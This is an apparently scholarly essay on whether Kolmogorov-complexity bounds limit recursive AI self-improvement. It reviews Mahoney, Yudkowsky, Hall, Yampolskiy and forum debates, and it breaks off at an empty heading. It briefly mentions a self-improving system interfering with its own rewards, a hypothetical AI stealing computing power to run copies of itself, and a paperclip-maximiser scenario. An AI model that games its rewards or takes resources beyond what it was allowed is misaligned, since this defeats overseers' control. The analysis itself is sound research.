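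Scott objected to the "of course". Nobody has ruled out that every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory is also solvable quickly. If that were so, a more powerful machine could solve problems that a weaker one couldn't, but it couldn't prove to the weaker machine that it was solving them.

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited computing power. His system lists all its possible experiences, but a single page of 2,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30, can be filled in about 10²⁹⁵⁴ ways, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real AI could never find the proof by listing pages, so it would have to read it in the sky. His comparison of the RNA strand with the ecology also depended on how much each can do in a given time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure.

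Another reader objected that Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how complicated anything is. There is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a very low complexity, because a short program can go through all possible proofs and stop at the first one that works. Its complexity is lower than that of some textbook proofs in basic calculus. The reader wrote that a mathematician who saw the proof would still find it extremely complicated, and would not care that a tiny program had generated it. The objection counts against Yudkowsky's use of K in the same post to judge which theories are simple, but it helps his case against the sceptics. If K is such a poor measure of how hard a proof is to find or follow, we can't infer much from a limit on K about what a human or artificial mathematician can achieve.

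A measure that includes running time might give sceptics a better argument. Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. The 400-bit civilisation is not simple by this measure, because even the logarithm of its running time is too large to write out. The tournament would take 10⁵⁶ steps if each organism were allowed 10¹². The base-2 logarithm of that total adds only about 186 bits, even though a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to finish.

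*Computation complexity of AGI design* hypothesizes that programs with general intelligence have high Levin complexity, and argues that there is therefore a significant probability that creating AGI from scratch is intractable. Evolution found such a program, but this may tell us little about the difficulty, because only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to observe the result. The post finds the timing of human evolution consistent with the hypothesis, which is fairly weak evidence for it. Even if the first such program is nearly impossible to find, improving an existing one could be much easier.

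Yudkowsky's reply is also mostly about mathematics, where a mind can in principle work everything out for itself. Much practical knowledge can't be worked out that way. A list of a million randomly assigned ten-digit phone numbers contains about 33 million bits, and the non-increase bound prevents a closed 400-bit program from picking out the correct list, although the program could print every possible one. Yudkowsky accounts for this kind of knowledge when he remarks that observation tells a mind where it is, but "where it is" then has to include every accidental fact about the place, such as its languages, its laws and the people who live there.

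A reader named Will objected that mathematicians get different truths depending on whether they accept the parallel postulate, one of the axioms of Euclid's geometry, and that which truths apply in the real world depends on where you are. Yudkowsky answered that mathematical truths are about which axioms imply which theorems. Will then imagined asking the great civilisation, after it had run for a googol years, whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. The answer is yes in Euclid's geometry and no in others. Will argued that a system that knows every mathematical truth is not powerful unless it also knows which of them apply to the problem at hand. Yudkowsky was right about what mathematical truths are, but someone who wants to know about the triangles in a particular universe still has to measure one.

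## How do published surveys of limits treat the argument?

Hall's *Self-improving AI* came out in September 2007, nine months before Mahoney posted his list to SL4. Hall asks whether a learning machine can reach a level of ability from which it can improve itself without limit. He calls this level "universality", by analogy with the universal computer.

A machine could be as intelligent as a person and still fall short of universality. People might build such an AI, and it might build its equal, without anyone ever producing a better one. Speed alone would not make it universal either. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast at the same cost and could read a book in a second. He found it hard not to consider such a mind more powerful than a human one, but tried to separate its speed from the question of what it could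 ever learn. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on speed, so even if the complexity argument succeeded, it would not rule out such a machine.

### The bootstrap fallacy and the complexity barrier

The case for calling unlimited self-improvement a fallacy rests mostly on past failures. Animals learn, but only up to a ceiling, and Hall remarks that chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. AM and Eurisko, two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but then stopped making progress. A more theoretical objection is that every learner needs a bias, a built-in expectation about what it will find, and that a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower. Sceptics conclude that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

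None of this involves the non-increase bound. Hall uses the mathematics of program length, but to argue for universality. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It finds any regularity there is, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and infers that no impossibility theorem could set a fixed limit on learning.

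Legg's theorem is compatible with Hall's point. It puts a worst-case ceiling on each predictor, but a more complex predictor can have a higher ceiling, so no single ceiling applies to all predictors. Hall's point doesn't show, however, that a closed program could build the predictors with higher ceilings.

The phrase "complexity barrier" comes from von Neumann's work on machines that reproduce. In the late 1940s he wondered why machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. His answer was that machines above a certain size can build others as good as themselves or better.

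Von Neumann admitted that he had no adequate name for the quantity his threshold refers to. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his description of it as "the potentiality to do things". He said explicitly that he meant how involved an object's purposeful operations are, not how involved the object itself is. His threshold therefore concerns capability, not Kolmogorov complexity, and it contradicts the conclusion of the complexity argument.

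Von Neumann imagined an automaton that floats among many spare parts and carries a tape describing itself. The automaton follows the tape to build a new body, then copies the tape and puts the copy inside. This design explains how a machine can build its equal, but not where a better description would come from. If a random copying error improves the tape, the offspring will inherit the improvement, but under the bound, that error counts as outside information.

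Zhang and colleagues suggest that the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton could measure the threshold. By that measure the threshold is very low, since some programs of under a hundred characters print their own code, yet these programs don't improve anything. For language models, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a system can obtain and use an adequate description of itself, rather than assuming that any such measure gives a threshold. They judge that current models have not been shown to do this fully.

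Hall uses von Neumann's work as an analogy. Living cells reproduce themselves, but someone might have concluded that nothing can because no factory could. He compares a self-improving mind to an animal that grows by eating, at first in nibbles and later in gulps. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't help with closed systems because the animal's food comes from outside.

Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of universality. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways and die, but there seems to be no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. Anyone who could build a human-level AI could build a community of them, so Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible. But scientists learn by experiment, so the community is an open system and the complexity argument doesn't apply to it.

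Hall nevertheless expected a slower takeoff than others imagined, because a takeoff would need a whole community of AIs as capable as research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". His prediction about programmers now looks wrong. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, report the AI company Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026. They add that choosing which problems to work on remains a bottleneck, which fits Hall's view that the research community matters more than the individual programmer.

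### Yampolskiy's catalogue

Yampolskiy's two 2015 papers on limits amount to one survey. The shorter one, presented at an AGI conference in Berlin, repeats the longer one's discussion of limits almost word for word, so the complexity argument in both papers has not been assessed twice independently. A third 2015 paper by Yampolskiy, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, classifies self-improving programs.

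The survey collects obstacles of very different kinds.

| Kind of obstacle | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | Limits on the speed, communication and energy use of computers, and on the matter available to build them |
| The problems themselves | Checkers is already solved, some problems have no general solution, and others probably take too long to solve exactly |
| Program complexity | Mahoney's O(log n) result, and the claim that no machine can output a more complex one |
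| Testing | No general method can tell from a program's code whether it is intelligent; a new version may be better at chess but worse at poker |
| Logic | A consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove that everything it proves is true; a system may postpone a change forever |
| Motives | A system may interfere with its own rewards instead of becoming more capable |
| Self-understanding | A system may be too complex to understand itself, or may lack the memory to simulate itself |
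| Errors | Bugs too small to notice may build up over many generations |

Many of these limits would slow self-improvement or stop it at some distant point, but would not prevent it from starting. Yampolskiy makes this point about the computational upper limits. He thinks current systems are probably very far below them, so even a process that eventually stopped could produce what people today would call superintelligence.

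Yampolskiy includes the two entries on program complexity without noting that they conflict. An endless line of programs, each better than the last in Mahoney's sense, must contain infinitely many different programs. By de Blanc's counting argument, some of them must be more complex than the programs that built them. So if recursive self-improvement as Mahoney defined it is possible, a machine can output a more complex machine, and the entry that denies this is false.

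He introduces the false claim with the words "it has been argued", just after comparing intelligence to energy. On that comparison, a machine that produces more intelligence would be like a perpetual motion machine. But the conservation of energy gives little support to a limit on intelligence, because anyone can copy a program without using up the original.

An attempted proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible follows immediately. Suppose a program that cannot solve some problem changes itself and then solves it. The changes were part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything the program could do after rewriting itself any number of times. If it means "can solve within an hour" instead, there is no contradiction when a program fails, spends a week building a faster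 version of itself, and that version succeeds in ten minutes. This is what most people mean by improvement.

### From O(log n) to "very limited"

Yampolskiy infers from Mahoney's result that the gain in knowledge is "very limited", but this limit applies to real AI systems only if both the closure premise and the capability premise hold.

If the closure premise fails, the logarithm no longer limits the growth in complexity. Ignoring the constant, a closed system can gain about 40 bits in a billion generations. A system that downloads a single megabyte takes in eight million bits, 200,000 times as many. The file may be worthless, but the bound no longer shows that the system learned almost nothing.

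If the capability premise fails, a system may not need the extra bits. Suppose a program sorts a list of a million names by comparing every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. It then rewrites itself to sort the list in halves and merge them, which takes about 20 million. The new version needs 25,000 times fewer comparisons, but both methods fit in a few lines of code.

Yampolskiy commits to neither premise. He leaves open whether self-improvement can happen in an isolated system, and he is inconsistent about the capability premise. In the longer paper, he assumes it when he writes of inventing "a more capable and so a more complex system", but later lists the relationship between intelligence and the minimum size of a program as an open question.

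Yampolskiy also proposes a contrary hypothesis, which he calls RSI Convergence Theory. If intelligence has an upper limit, he expects self-improving systems to reach it and then shrink their code to gain speed, until they find the smallest program with that ability. They would end up resembling AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which has unlimited computing power and always makes the best decision it can from its experience. AIXI is incomputable, but its definition takes only a few lines. If Yampolskiy is right, the most capable systems might be simpler than some of their predecessors.

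So he reports the complexity argument more than he endorses it. He predicts that the debate will continue until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a self-improving system, which suggests he does not think Mahoney has already found such an obstacle.

### Where the citations lead

The O(log n) result comes from an unpublished 2010 paper by Mahoney, which Yampolskiy cites as a PDF on Mahoney's own website. That doesn't make the proof wrong, and its result agrees with the easy logarithmic bound for any closed line of successors. But Yampolskiy's citation is not evidence that other mathematicians have checked the conclusions Mahoney drew from it.

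The longer paper cites Mahoney's SL4 message of 15 June 2008 for the claim that no machine can output a more complex one, which is a single line in a list there. The conference paper instead cites his message of 20 June, which discusses chess, factoring and the difficulty of finding good tests but does not contain the claim. The longer paper correctly cites the 20 June message for a different point, that a solved game leaves no room for improvement. The two references apparently became one when Yampolskiy shortened the paper.

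The survey also contains close counterparts to two more of Mahoney's four arguments against self-improvement, but doesn't cite him for them. One is that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent, and the other is that nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200. Yampolskiy may have found these ideas elsewhere, but if he took them from Mahoney, a large share of Mahoney's arguments had passed from a mailing list into conference proceedings.

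The survey presents the argument but not the main replies to it. Yampolskiy mentions neither McCabe nor de Blanc, who had refuted the claim about machines. Neither 2015 reference list includes Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence*, although both include other work by him.

### Two different logarithms

Right after presenting Mahoney's result, Yampolskiy writes that Yudkowsky "also considers" logarithmic returns on cognitive reinvestment. Mahoney and Yudkowsky were writing about different quantities, though the word "also" suggests that they had reached similar conclusions.

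In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much an AI gains by using its improved abilities to improve itself further. He borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons each neutron goes on to produce. (It is unrelated to the K of Kolmogorov complexity.) In the first nuclear reactor, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons still doubled every two minutes.

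If each improvement to an AI allows another half as big, their total never exceeds twice the first. If each allows another 10 per cent bigger, the 26th is about eleven times as big as the first. Yudkowsky describes three views of what would happen, where k is the size of each improvement relative to the one before. He calls them fizzle, for k below one, combustion, for k slightly above one, and explosion, for k far above one.

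On the view that an intelligence explosion would fizzle, the easy discoveries run out and the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially, so an AI that does an amount of work w gets a return of only log(w). Reinvesting that return hardly helps, because it raises the return only to log(w + log(w)). With a million units of work and logarithms to base 2, the first return is about 19.93, and reinvesting it adds less than 0.0001.

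Yampolskiy gives a different formula, log(n) + log(log(n)) + .... Sums of that form occur in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity as the number of bits needed to write down a generation number. This makes the two subjects look more alike than they are.

A comparison of two imaginary AI systems after 20 generations shows how much they can differ. The first is closed, and each generation finds a way to work twice as fast as the last. The second reads a billion new bits in every generation, but each equal step in ability takes ten times as much work as the one before.

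| | Closed system | System that reads new data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rise in complexity | About 9 bits, plus a constant | Up to about 20 billion bits |
| Gain in capability | About a million times as fast | 20 equal steps |
| Return on work | Constant or better, if each doubling takes no more work than the last | Logarithmic |

The closed system undergoes an intelligence explosion while staying within Mahoney's limit, at least until it runs out of ways to get faster. The other system's improvement tapers off even though it exceeds the limit.

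The logarithmic bound on complexity is a theorem about closed programs, whereas logarithmic returns are a guess about how hard it is to find improvements. Yudkowsky presents the view that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out as one of several positions, and defends a rapid takeoff in a long section of his report.

### What other authors use instead

Yudkowsky's report focuses on how large the returns would be. He refers readers to other authors, including the philosopher David Chalmers, for replies to claims that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle, such as those based on Gödel's theorem.

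In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers argues that if each AI can design a slightly better one, a long enough series of them leads to superintelligence. His argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. One obstacle he considers is that the ability to design better software may not correlate with any other ability people care about. These claims are about how abilities are related and don't involve the length of the programs.

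Hutter knows the non-increase bound well, but Yampolskiy instead cites his 2012 article *Can Intelligence Explode?* for the possibility that intelligence has a maximum and that minds at that level differ only in speed and available information. Such a maximum would apply to open systems as well as closed ones.

The philosopher David Thorstad, a leading sceptic about an intelligence explosion, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that its defenders have not justified their assumptions about growth. He objects that good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, physical resources are limited, and large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance. None of these objections depends on Kolmogorov complexity. A sceptic would have good reason to cite a theorem that settled the matter, so the omission suggests that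 the complexity argument has little standing among philosophers. This is weak evidence, because he may not have known of the argument, and leaving it out does not refute it.

Recent technical work discusses information more often, but usually in other ways. Zhang and colleagues do cite Mahoney's 2010 paper for "logarithmic growth limits", which they think restrict self-improvement without ruling it out. This is a more careful reading than Yampolskiy's, but the limits still apply only to closed systems.

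*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) covers physical and economic limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, the capacity of memory and communication channels, and the returns on capital. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) considers agents that may revise their answers a finite number of times. Such an agent can guess that a program will run forever and change its answer if the program stops. Every answer is eventually right, but the agent has no general way of knowing which are final. This procedure takes only a few lines of code, so the obstacle is not a shortage of bits.

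METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, treats recursive self-improvement as an economic feedback. METR (2026) notes that people disagree about whether any feedback from AI to AI development counts as recursive self-improvement, or only strong feedback. Unlike Mahoney's definition, neither usage excludes data from outside the system.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classed only 60 as being about foundations, limits and safety. For an information-theoretic limit, they cite work by Hector Zenil. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) combines the data-processing inequality (processing data cannot add Shannon information about its source) with Leonid Levin's results on the non-growth of algorithmic information. Zenil states that the analysis changes when external data, tools or feedback from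 an environment are involved.

Evaluation is the problem that Chen and colleagues find everywhere. A system can train itself on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers, but it does worse where there is no reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. They count 318 papers on self-evaluation, more than five times as many as on foundations, limits and safety combined. Mahoney also raised this difficulty in 2008, when he asked how an agent could test whether its offspring were smarter than itself. The difficulty has since received far more attention than his line about Turing machines.

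## What happened when the argument returned to online forums?

After Yudkowsky's post, sceptics brought the argument back to LessWrong at least three times, and in 2025 a related one appeared on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. These arguments relied on different theorems and did not always lead to the same conclusion.

### What counts as a predictor?

One LessWrong user was confident that people could create superhuman AI but unsure that an AI could optimise itself. The user quoted Legg's conclusion that powerful predictors exist but that "mathematical analysis cannot be used to discover these algorithms".

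The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some set of axioms could prove, for any number n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A program could then search through all possible proofs and print the first predictor that has one. For n = 1,000,000, the program would need about 20 bits to write n in binary, plus a fixed part containing the axioms and the search. But by Legg's theorem, the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about a million bits. If the fixed part is small, this is impossible, because a predictor can't be more complex than the length of a program that prints it. So above some value of n, which depends on the axioms, no such proof exists.

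An AI that refused to build a successor without a proof of this kind would get stuck. People who demanded the same proof would get stuck too, yet the sceptic expected people to succeed. Neither has to demand one, because both can test a new program or prove something more modest, such as that it gives the same answers as the old one in less time.

Another LessWrong user thought that if people could build a mind smarter than their own, that mind could probably build a still smarter one, and so on. How explosive this would be depended on how long each generation took. The process would last millennia if each generation took centuries, but the machines might be far ahead of people "by lunchtime" if each took minutes.

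The exchange about Legg then stalled over the meaning of "predictor". One participant insisted that if a trivial algorithm can predict a sequence, the sequence must have low Kolmogorov complexity. Another pointed out that Legg's predictors only have to stop making mistakes eventually, and gave the example of a gigabyte of random data repeated forever. Its complexity is about eight billion bits, but a tiny program can memorise the first gigabyte and predict everything after it.

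The objector replied that the predictor has to remember what it read: "Now it's 1 GB heavy." The other participant took this as a refusal to accept Legg's definitions, and they got no further.

Both sides had a point, because one was counting only the program and the other was counting the program plus its memory. The program is tiny when it starts, but after it has learned, its memory holds eight billion bits, or one gigabyte. All of those bits came from the data, which the non-increase bound allows. Needing a gigabyte of information therefore doesn't prevent a system from improving itself if it can take in data.

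### Three possibilities

A later LessWrong post asked whether Kolmogorov complexity puts a bound on self-improving AI. If a string S has complexity K, an AI smaller than that can rewrite itself as often as it likes and still not single out S. It could print every possible string, and S would be among them, but it couldn't pick S from the list. Now suppose that S is the source code of a mind better than every mind with a complexity below K. Apart from the usual constant, this leaves three possibilities:

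- The best minds need only a limited amount of complexity, and humanity has already reached it.
- The universe contains new information that people or machines can use to build more complex minds.
- Some levels of intelligence are out of reach.

The post went further than Mahoney's single line by leaving two questions open. One was whether the best minds need only limited complexity, in which case the capability premise fails above that level. The other was whether useful new information is available, which would make the closure premise false.

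One reader chose limited complexity, "for all practical purposes". This reader took the relevant K to be roughly all the information the human race has, plus whatever else in the universe it can recruit, so the ceiling may be extremely high. A machine's size and speed barely affect K, much as McCabe had argued with his billion PCs. The reader therefore needed to assume only that some recipe for thinking is, with enough hardware, as good in principle as any other, and that this recipe is not vastly longer than everything humanity has written. Nobody can test that assumption, but it is much weaker than assuming that one small program contains everything worth knowing about how to think.

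Another reader called the same possibility demonstrably false because one Turing machine can solve problems that another cannot. The theorems about prediction and halting support this objection if intelligence includes every mathematical problem, but they don't contradict a claim limited to practical purposes. The reader also thought it obvious that a program with more memory could become more complex by learning, and thought that some gaps in intelligence would be too large to cross.

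The same reader observed that one program can be better at a task than another without being more complex. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than almost every human but was much simpler than a human mind. The example is limited because most of what is in a human mind has nothing to do with Go.

One reader made a more ambitious reply, that AGI itself has a very low Kolmogorov complexity. A short program could run every possible program on a test of intelligence for some huge number of steps and output the best one. Its description needs only the test, the number of steps and a simple search. Someone objected that no program can compute Legg's formal measure of intelligence, the obvious choice of test, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. The reader answered that a computable version exists and that its creator had used it to test learning algorithms and even people.

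The objector also raised the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method is better than any other on average over all logically possible environments. To do well, an agent would have to know something about its environment, and that knowledge requires bits of information. The reader replied that these theorems assume total ignorance. If some program generated the environment, and shorter programs are more likely, then some agents are better than others. This assumption takes very few bits to state, although it might be wrong. The reader admitted that searching through programs this way would need unimaginably large computers, so the argument supports Yudkowsky's claim that something simple can be very capable but doesn't show how to build such a thing.

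Other readers thought real machines would run out of time or memory long before they reached a limit on K. One imagined a machine that never halts and runs every possible program in parallel, and so contains ever more intelligent minds. Another replied that such a machine would be "slightly less effective than a rock" at doing anything in the world, and would need infinite storage. A reader who calculated how much an AI's observations and actions add to the limit also expected memory and computing time to be the stricter constraints.

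Forum users also pointed out that most modern computers contain a source of physical randomness. Even a computer with no network connection can therefore take in unlimited random bits, so it doesn't automatically satisfy the closure premise.

One reader worried that talk of an upper bound would make the limit sound tighter than it was. The argument doesn't show that the limit would stop anyone from building an AI that turned everything into paperclips, since a machine can be below the highest possible intelligence and still be far more intelligent than humans.

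### Anton's argument

The Twitter user Anton (@atroyn) was more categorical and also tried to prove the capability premise. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes the following argument from him:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every predicting program has a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest string that expresses it.
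3. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world more accurately, so it has to express more of the world's complexity and must be more complex itself.
4. If a simpler program predicted the world just as well, there would be a contradiction, because the first program's complexity was supposed to be the minimum for its level of intelligence.
5. Recursive self-improvement needs a program p₁ to output a better predictor p₂, which must therefore be more complex than p₁.
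6. No program can do this, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

The last step ignores the constant in the non-increase bound, but that is easy to fix. The serious mistake is in the third step. A predictor is a function from observations to predictions, and its complexity is the length of the shortest description of that function. *Contra Anton* points out that an ideal reasoner can be easy to describe. It needs a rule for how plausible each hypothesis is before any evidence, such as Solomonoff's preference for short programs, and a way to approximate the ideal calculation. A poor reasoner may be much harder to describe because a full description must include all its mistakes.

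For example, a correct program for adding two numbers below a million takes a line or two. A program that gets a million of the 10¹² possible sums wrong, with the errors scattered at random, is far more complex, because just listing which sums it gets wrong takes over 20 million bits. Replacing it with the correct program would therefore reduce the complexity.

A commenter applied the same idea to a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the starting position, the velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program has less data and makes better predictions. The commenter also imagined two programs predicting a collision between two objects. One has data on every atom of the first object but none on the second object. The better program has only the mass, position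 and velocity of both.

### Is the first program already the simplest?

Some commenters defended a more charitable reading of Anton's fourth step, under which it makes sense. Perhaps he meant p₁ to be the shortest program that predicts the world to a given standard. The addition program full of mistakes would not qualify. A more accurate program should then have to be longer than p₁.

Any program more accurate than p₁ also meets p₁'s standard, so it can't be shorter than p₁, but it might be the same length. If it is only a few bits longer, the constant in the bound may still allow p₁ to write it. Anton's argument requires the better program to be much more complex, which doesn't follow even on the charitable reading.

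Under this reading, k also changes meaning between the second and fourth steps of the argument. In the second step, a program's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes exactly the same predictions, mistakes included, but in the fourth it is the length of the shortest program that predicts at least as well. A commenter under *Contra Anton* noted that the minimal expression of one particular intelligence is not the minimal expression of every intelligence at that level.

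Most programs are longer than their accuracy requires, and another commenter thought the first AI that people wrote would almost certainly be one of them. Its authors would be trying to make it work rather than to make it as short as possible, and they have no general method for proving that a shorter program couldn't do as well. Any mistakes peculiar to it would add complexity without adding accuracy. Its successor could therefore be both better and simpler, and might still not be the simplest program at its own level of accuracy.

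One commenter accepted the charitable reading but didn't see why it ruled out self-improvement. The simplest predictor might write a better program, use that to write another, and then produce its prediction. An outsider who saw only the prediction would credit it to the original program, even though the process that produced it would look much like recursive self-improvement.

Another reader made a related point about an AI that builds a second AI, which then does something impressive. In one sense the first AI did it by building the second, but the second AI's existence still matters to anyone it affects. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this because the second AI counts as an intermediate step in the first one's computation.

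### The coin nobody has seen

Some people's first reaction was that Anton's argument would also rule out evolution and a child's learning. This is a fair objection to the argument as he stated it, since he never excluded outside information. A defender could repair the argument by adding the closure premise. It would then not apply to children or evolving species, because both take in information from their surroundings, but it would also not apply to an AI with a camera or an internet connection.

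One reader found a good deal of truth in Anton's position. If you toss a coin and hide the result, I can't find out which way it landed by building a smarter successor to tell me. Much of the world, like the coin, can't be learned by thought alone and has to be observed.

The reader didn't think that people who expect recursive self-improvement were overlooking this. An AI would start with three large unused resources:

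- **Inferences.** A system that knows the axioms of mathematics has not yet proved every theorem that follows from them.
- **Data.** No AI, the reader believed, had watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube.
- **Plans.** An early AGI would probably not be doing every remote job on the planet while also starting countless new projects.

An AI could improve by using these resources more fully and faster. It could speed up its own low-level code, or buy or steal enough computing power to run a million copies of itself working together. The reader thought the copies should count as self-improvement because one AI would have created a more powerful system, even if all the parts were identical.

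These resources answer the complexity argument in different ways. A computer in a sealed room could still draw unused inferences, so they count against the capability premise. Unused data matters only if the closure premise is false. The listed plans mostly involve acting in the world at scale, which an AI could do with skills it already had. None of this establishes how much each resource would help, and a sceptic could accept that all of them are available and still expect slow progress.

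A more sympathetic commenter under *Contra Anton* thought the argument "may be onto something". The commenter stated the bound correctly, including its constant, and combined it with Legg's theorem. Together, the two give Anton a sound argument about one worst-case kind of ability.

He also left out a program's ability to write a successor. His k describes only the program's predictions, but the bound concerns everything the program can do. A program might make very simple predictions and yet contain the code of a complicated successor, which it prints on request. To apply the theorem, one has to count both abilities.

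The commenter doubted that the result would matter much in practice. A program could find a faster program that provably makes the same inferences, which most people would call self-improvement. Since real predictors are part of the physical world, they could also improve their own hardware or bargain with other agents for better software.

### A claimed proof against AGI

On 13 July 2025, ICBTheory (2025) made a bolder claim on Hacker News, arguing in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* that Kolmogorov complexity rules out general intelligence in machines. The post introduced the third part of the Infinite Choice Barrier theory, whose other parts used computability and Shannon's information theory. *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, on LessWrong, has the same thesis.

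ICBTheory argued that many real problems, especially those involving social meaning and shifting contexts, have no description shorter than themselves. Since nobody can generalise from what they can't compress, ICBTheory concluded that no finite algorithm can learn to solve these problems. If that were right, there would be no human-level AI to begin a takeoff. Unlike Mahoney's and Anton's versions of the complexity argument, this one doesn't depend on what a program can write.

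Commenters immediately repeated the objection that the argument proves too much. A user called Tuna-Fish asked, "How is your brain doing it then?" Another, mindcrime, argued that the brain shows that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, and a third, mkl, added that a computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics, however slowly. One person accepted that humans might not be generally intelligent, but Tuna-Fish replied that a definition of general intelligence that excluded humans would be useless.

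Some replies under ICBTheory's post dealt with the mathematics more directly. The user pama noted that AGI doesn't have to solve every problem optimally, only as well as the best humans do. If a few problems really are incompressible, pama argued, a machine can memorise the human solutions. Another user, jhanschoo, accepted that any agent must do badly at some of infinitely many tasks, but pointed out that humans have never shown that they can do them all either.

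PeterStuer was unimpressed by the paper's examples. The first two tests seemed so lenient that a random sentence might pass, since one acceptable answer was to tell people to leave the classroom and stop asking senseless questions. The third test was an investment decision. By PeterStuer's account, the paper's author first reached the same decision as the AI, then changed it after learning something the AI had not been told, and marked the AI wrong. If so, this example, like the hidden coin, shows the value of extra information and not a limit on algorithms.

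A copy of the thread on frontpage, a site that displays Hacker News discussions, includes seven numbered replies by the paper's author. In one, the author told mkl that simulating a brain doesn't reproduce its abilities, just as simulated water isn't wet. But the author also defined AGI as a system that solves a wide range of problems at least as well as people do. By that definition, if a simulation of a mathematician produces correct proofs, the proofs are real and the simulation has the ability to produce them.

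Another reply relied on the theorem that there is no general way to prove that a description is the shortest possible. The author inferred that a system that discovers a concept can't know whether the concept is reusable. But recognizing a reusable concept doesn't require that proof. A file-compression program saves space without proving that no better compression exists, and a person can reuse a good idea without knowing whether it is the simplest one.

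The author also cited work by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple as confirmation, because language models in their tests failed at larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi is an especially poor example of incompressibility, because a program of a few lines can print all 1,048,575 moves of the shortest solution for 20 discs. The models must therefore have failed for some other reason.

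The author said that people escape the barrier because, although finite, they are not "symbol-bound" and can act before a problem has a clear structure. Kolmogorov complexity applies to the answers people write down as much as to those a machine prints, so the argument now rests instead on the claim that human thought does something no algorithm can. The theorems about Kolmogorov complexity give no reason to believe that claim. The user aetherson had already distinguished the paper's thesis from the much weaker claim that current language models won't lead to AGI. Evidence that today's models fail may support the weaker claim, but it can't establish a mathematical impossibility.

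In early 2026 the older form of the argument resurfaced on Hacker News in a discussion of training data. The user kingstnap quoted a recent paper that describes a paradox in which "information cannot be increased by deterministic processes", yet systems seem to learn a great deal from self-play and from synthetic data, which a model generates for training. Kingstnap wrote that a perfect reasoner could in theory deduce everything about chess from its rules, but that in practice playing the games out seems to provide useful information. A sceptic, slashdave, replied that the paper escapes the paradox by bringing in limits such as finite computing power, which makes it "kind of a different problem". Slashdave doubted that complicated concepts would emerge by themselves from enough data, particularly if a general-purpose model had to supply the missing data.

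## Do data, compute and the environment lift the limit?

Slashdave was right that a shortage of computing power is a different problem from a shortage of information. People who reject the complexity argument often conflate the two when they point out that real AI systems have data, compute and an environment. Data raises the limit on a successor's complexity. Compute makes results available sooner without changing that limit. An environment can supply data, and it also shows which changes improved a system.

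### What data adds

A LessWrong commenter worked out how much data can add. N-bit programs that don't interact with the world can produce only about 2^N different outputs in total. If a program has also made O bits of observations and taken A bits of actions, there are up to 2^(N+O+A) possible outcomes, and O and A can be huge compared with N. Specifying one of these outcomes takes N + O + A bits, so this is much the same as the non-increase bound with the input term restored.

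The commenter added that the figure is too high, because observations and actions contain a lot of repetition. The right number to add to N is the entropy of O and A together, roughly the number of bits needed to record them without redundancy. Actions may add nothing, because if a program chooses them by fixed rules, anyone who has the program and its observations can work out what it did.

This correction can be large. A human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so writing it out takes about six billion bits. Writing out two people's genomes separately takes about twelve billion. But people share nearly all their DNA, so someone who already has the first genome needs only tens of millions of bits to record the second.

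A closed system can gain about 30 bits over a billion generations, while one gigabyte of observations is eight billion bits. Even if nine-tenths of the gigabyte is repetition, the remaining 800 million bits are more than 25 million times the closed system's gain. McCabe's passing remark that real input makes the issue moot was therefore correct about the size of the bound.

The data may still be useless, since a gigabyte of radio static would raise the limit by the full eight billion bits.

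The commenter also pointed out that there are still only 2^N programs of N bits for people to write. An AI that observes the world can do things too complicated for anyone to have programmed in advance, which could be good news. But if its designers want it to behave in some complicated way across many environments, the commenter thought that this complexity would probably have to come from the code, and slightly wrong code could produce completely different behavior. Designers can now use training examples to specify some of what they want, though those examples also need a source.

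### What compute adds

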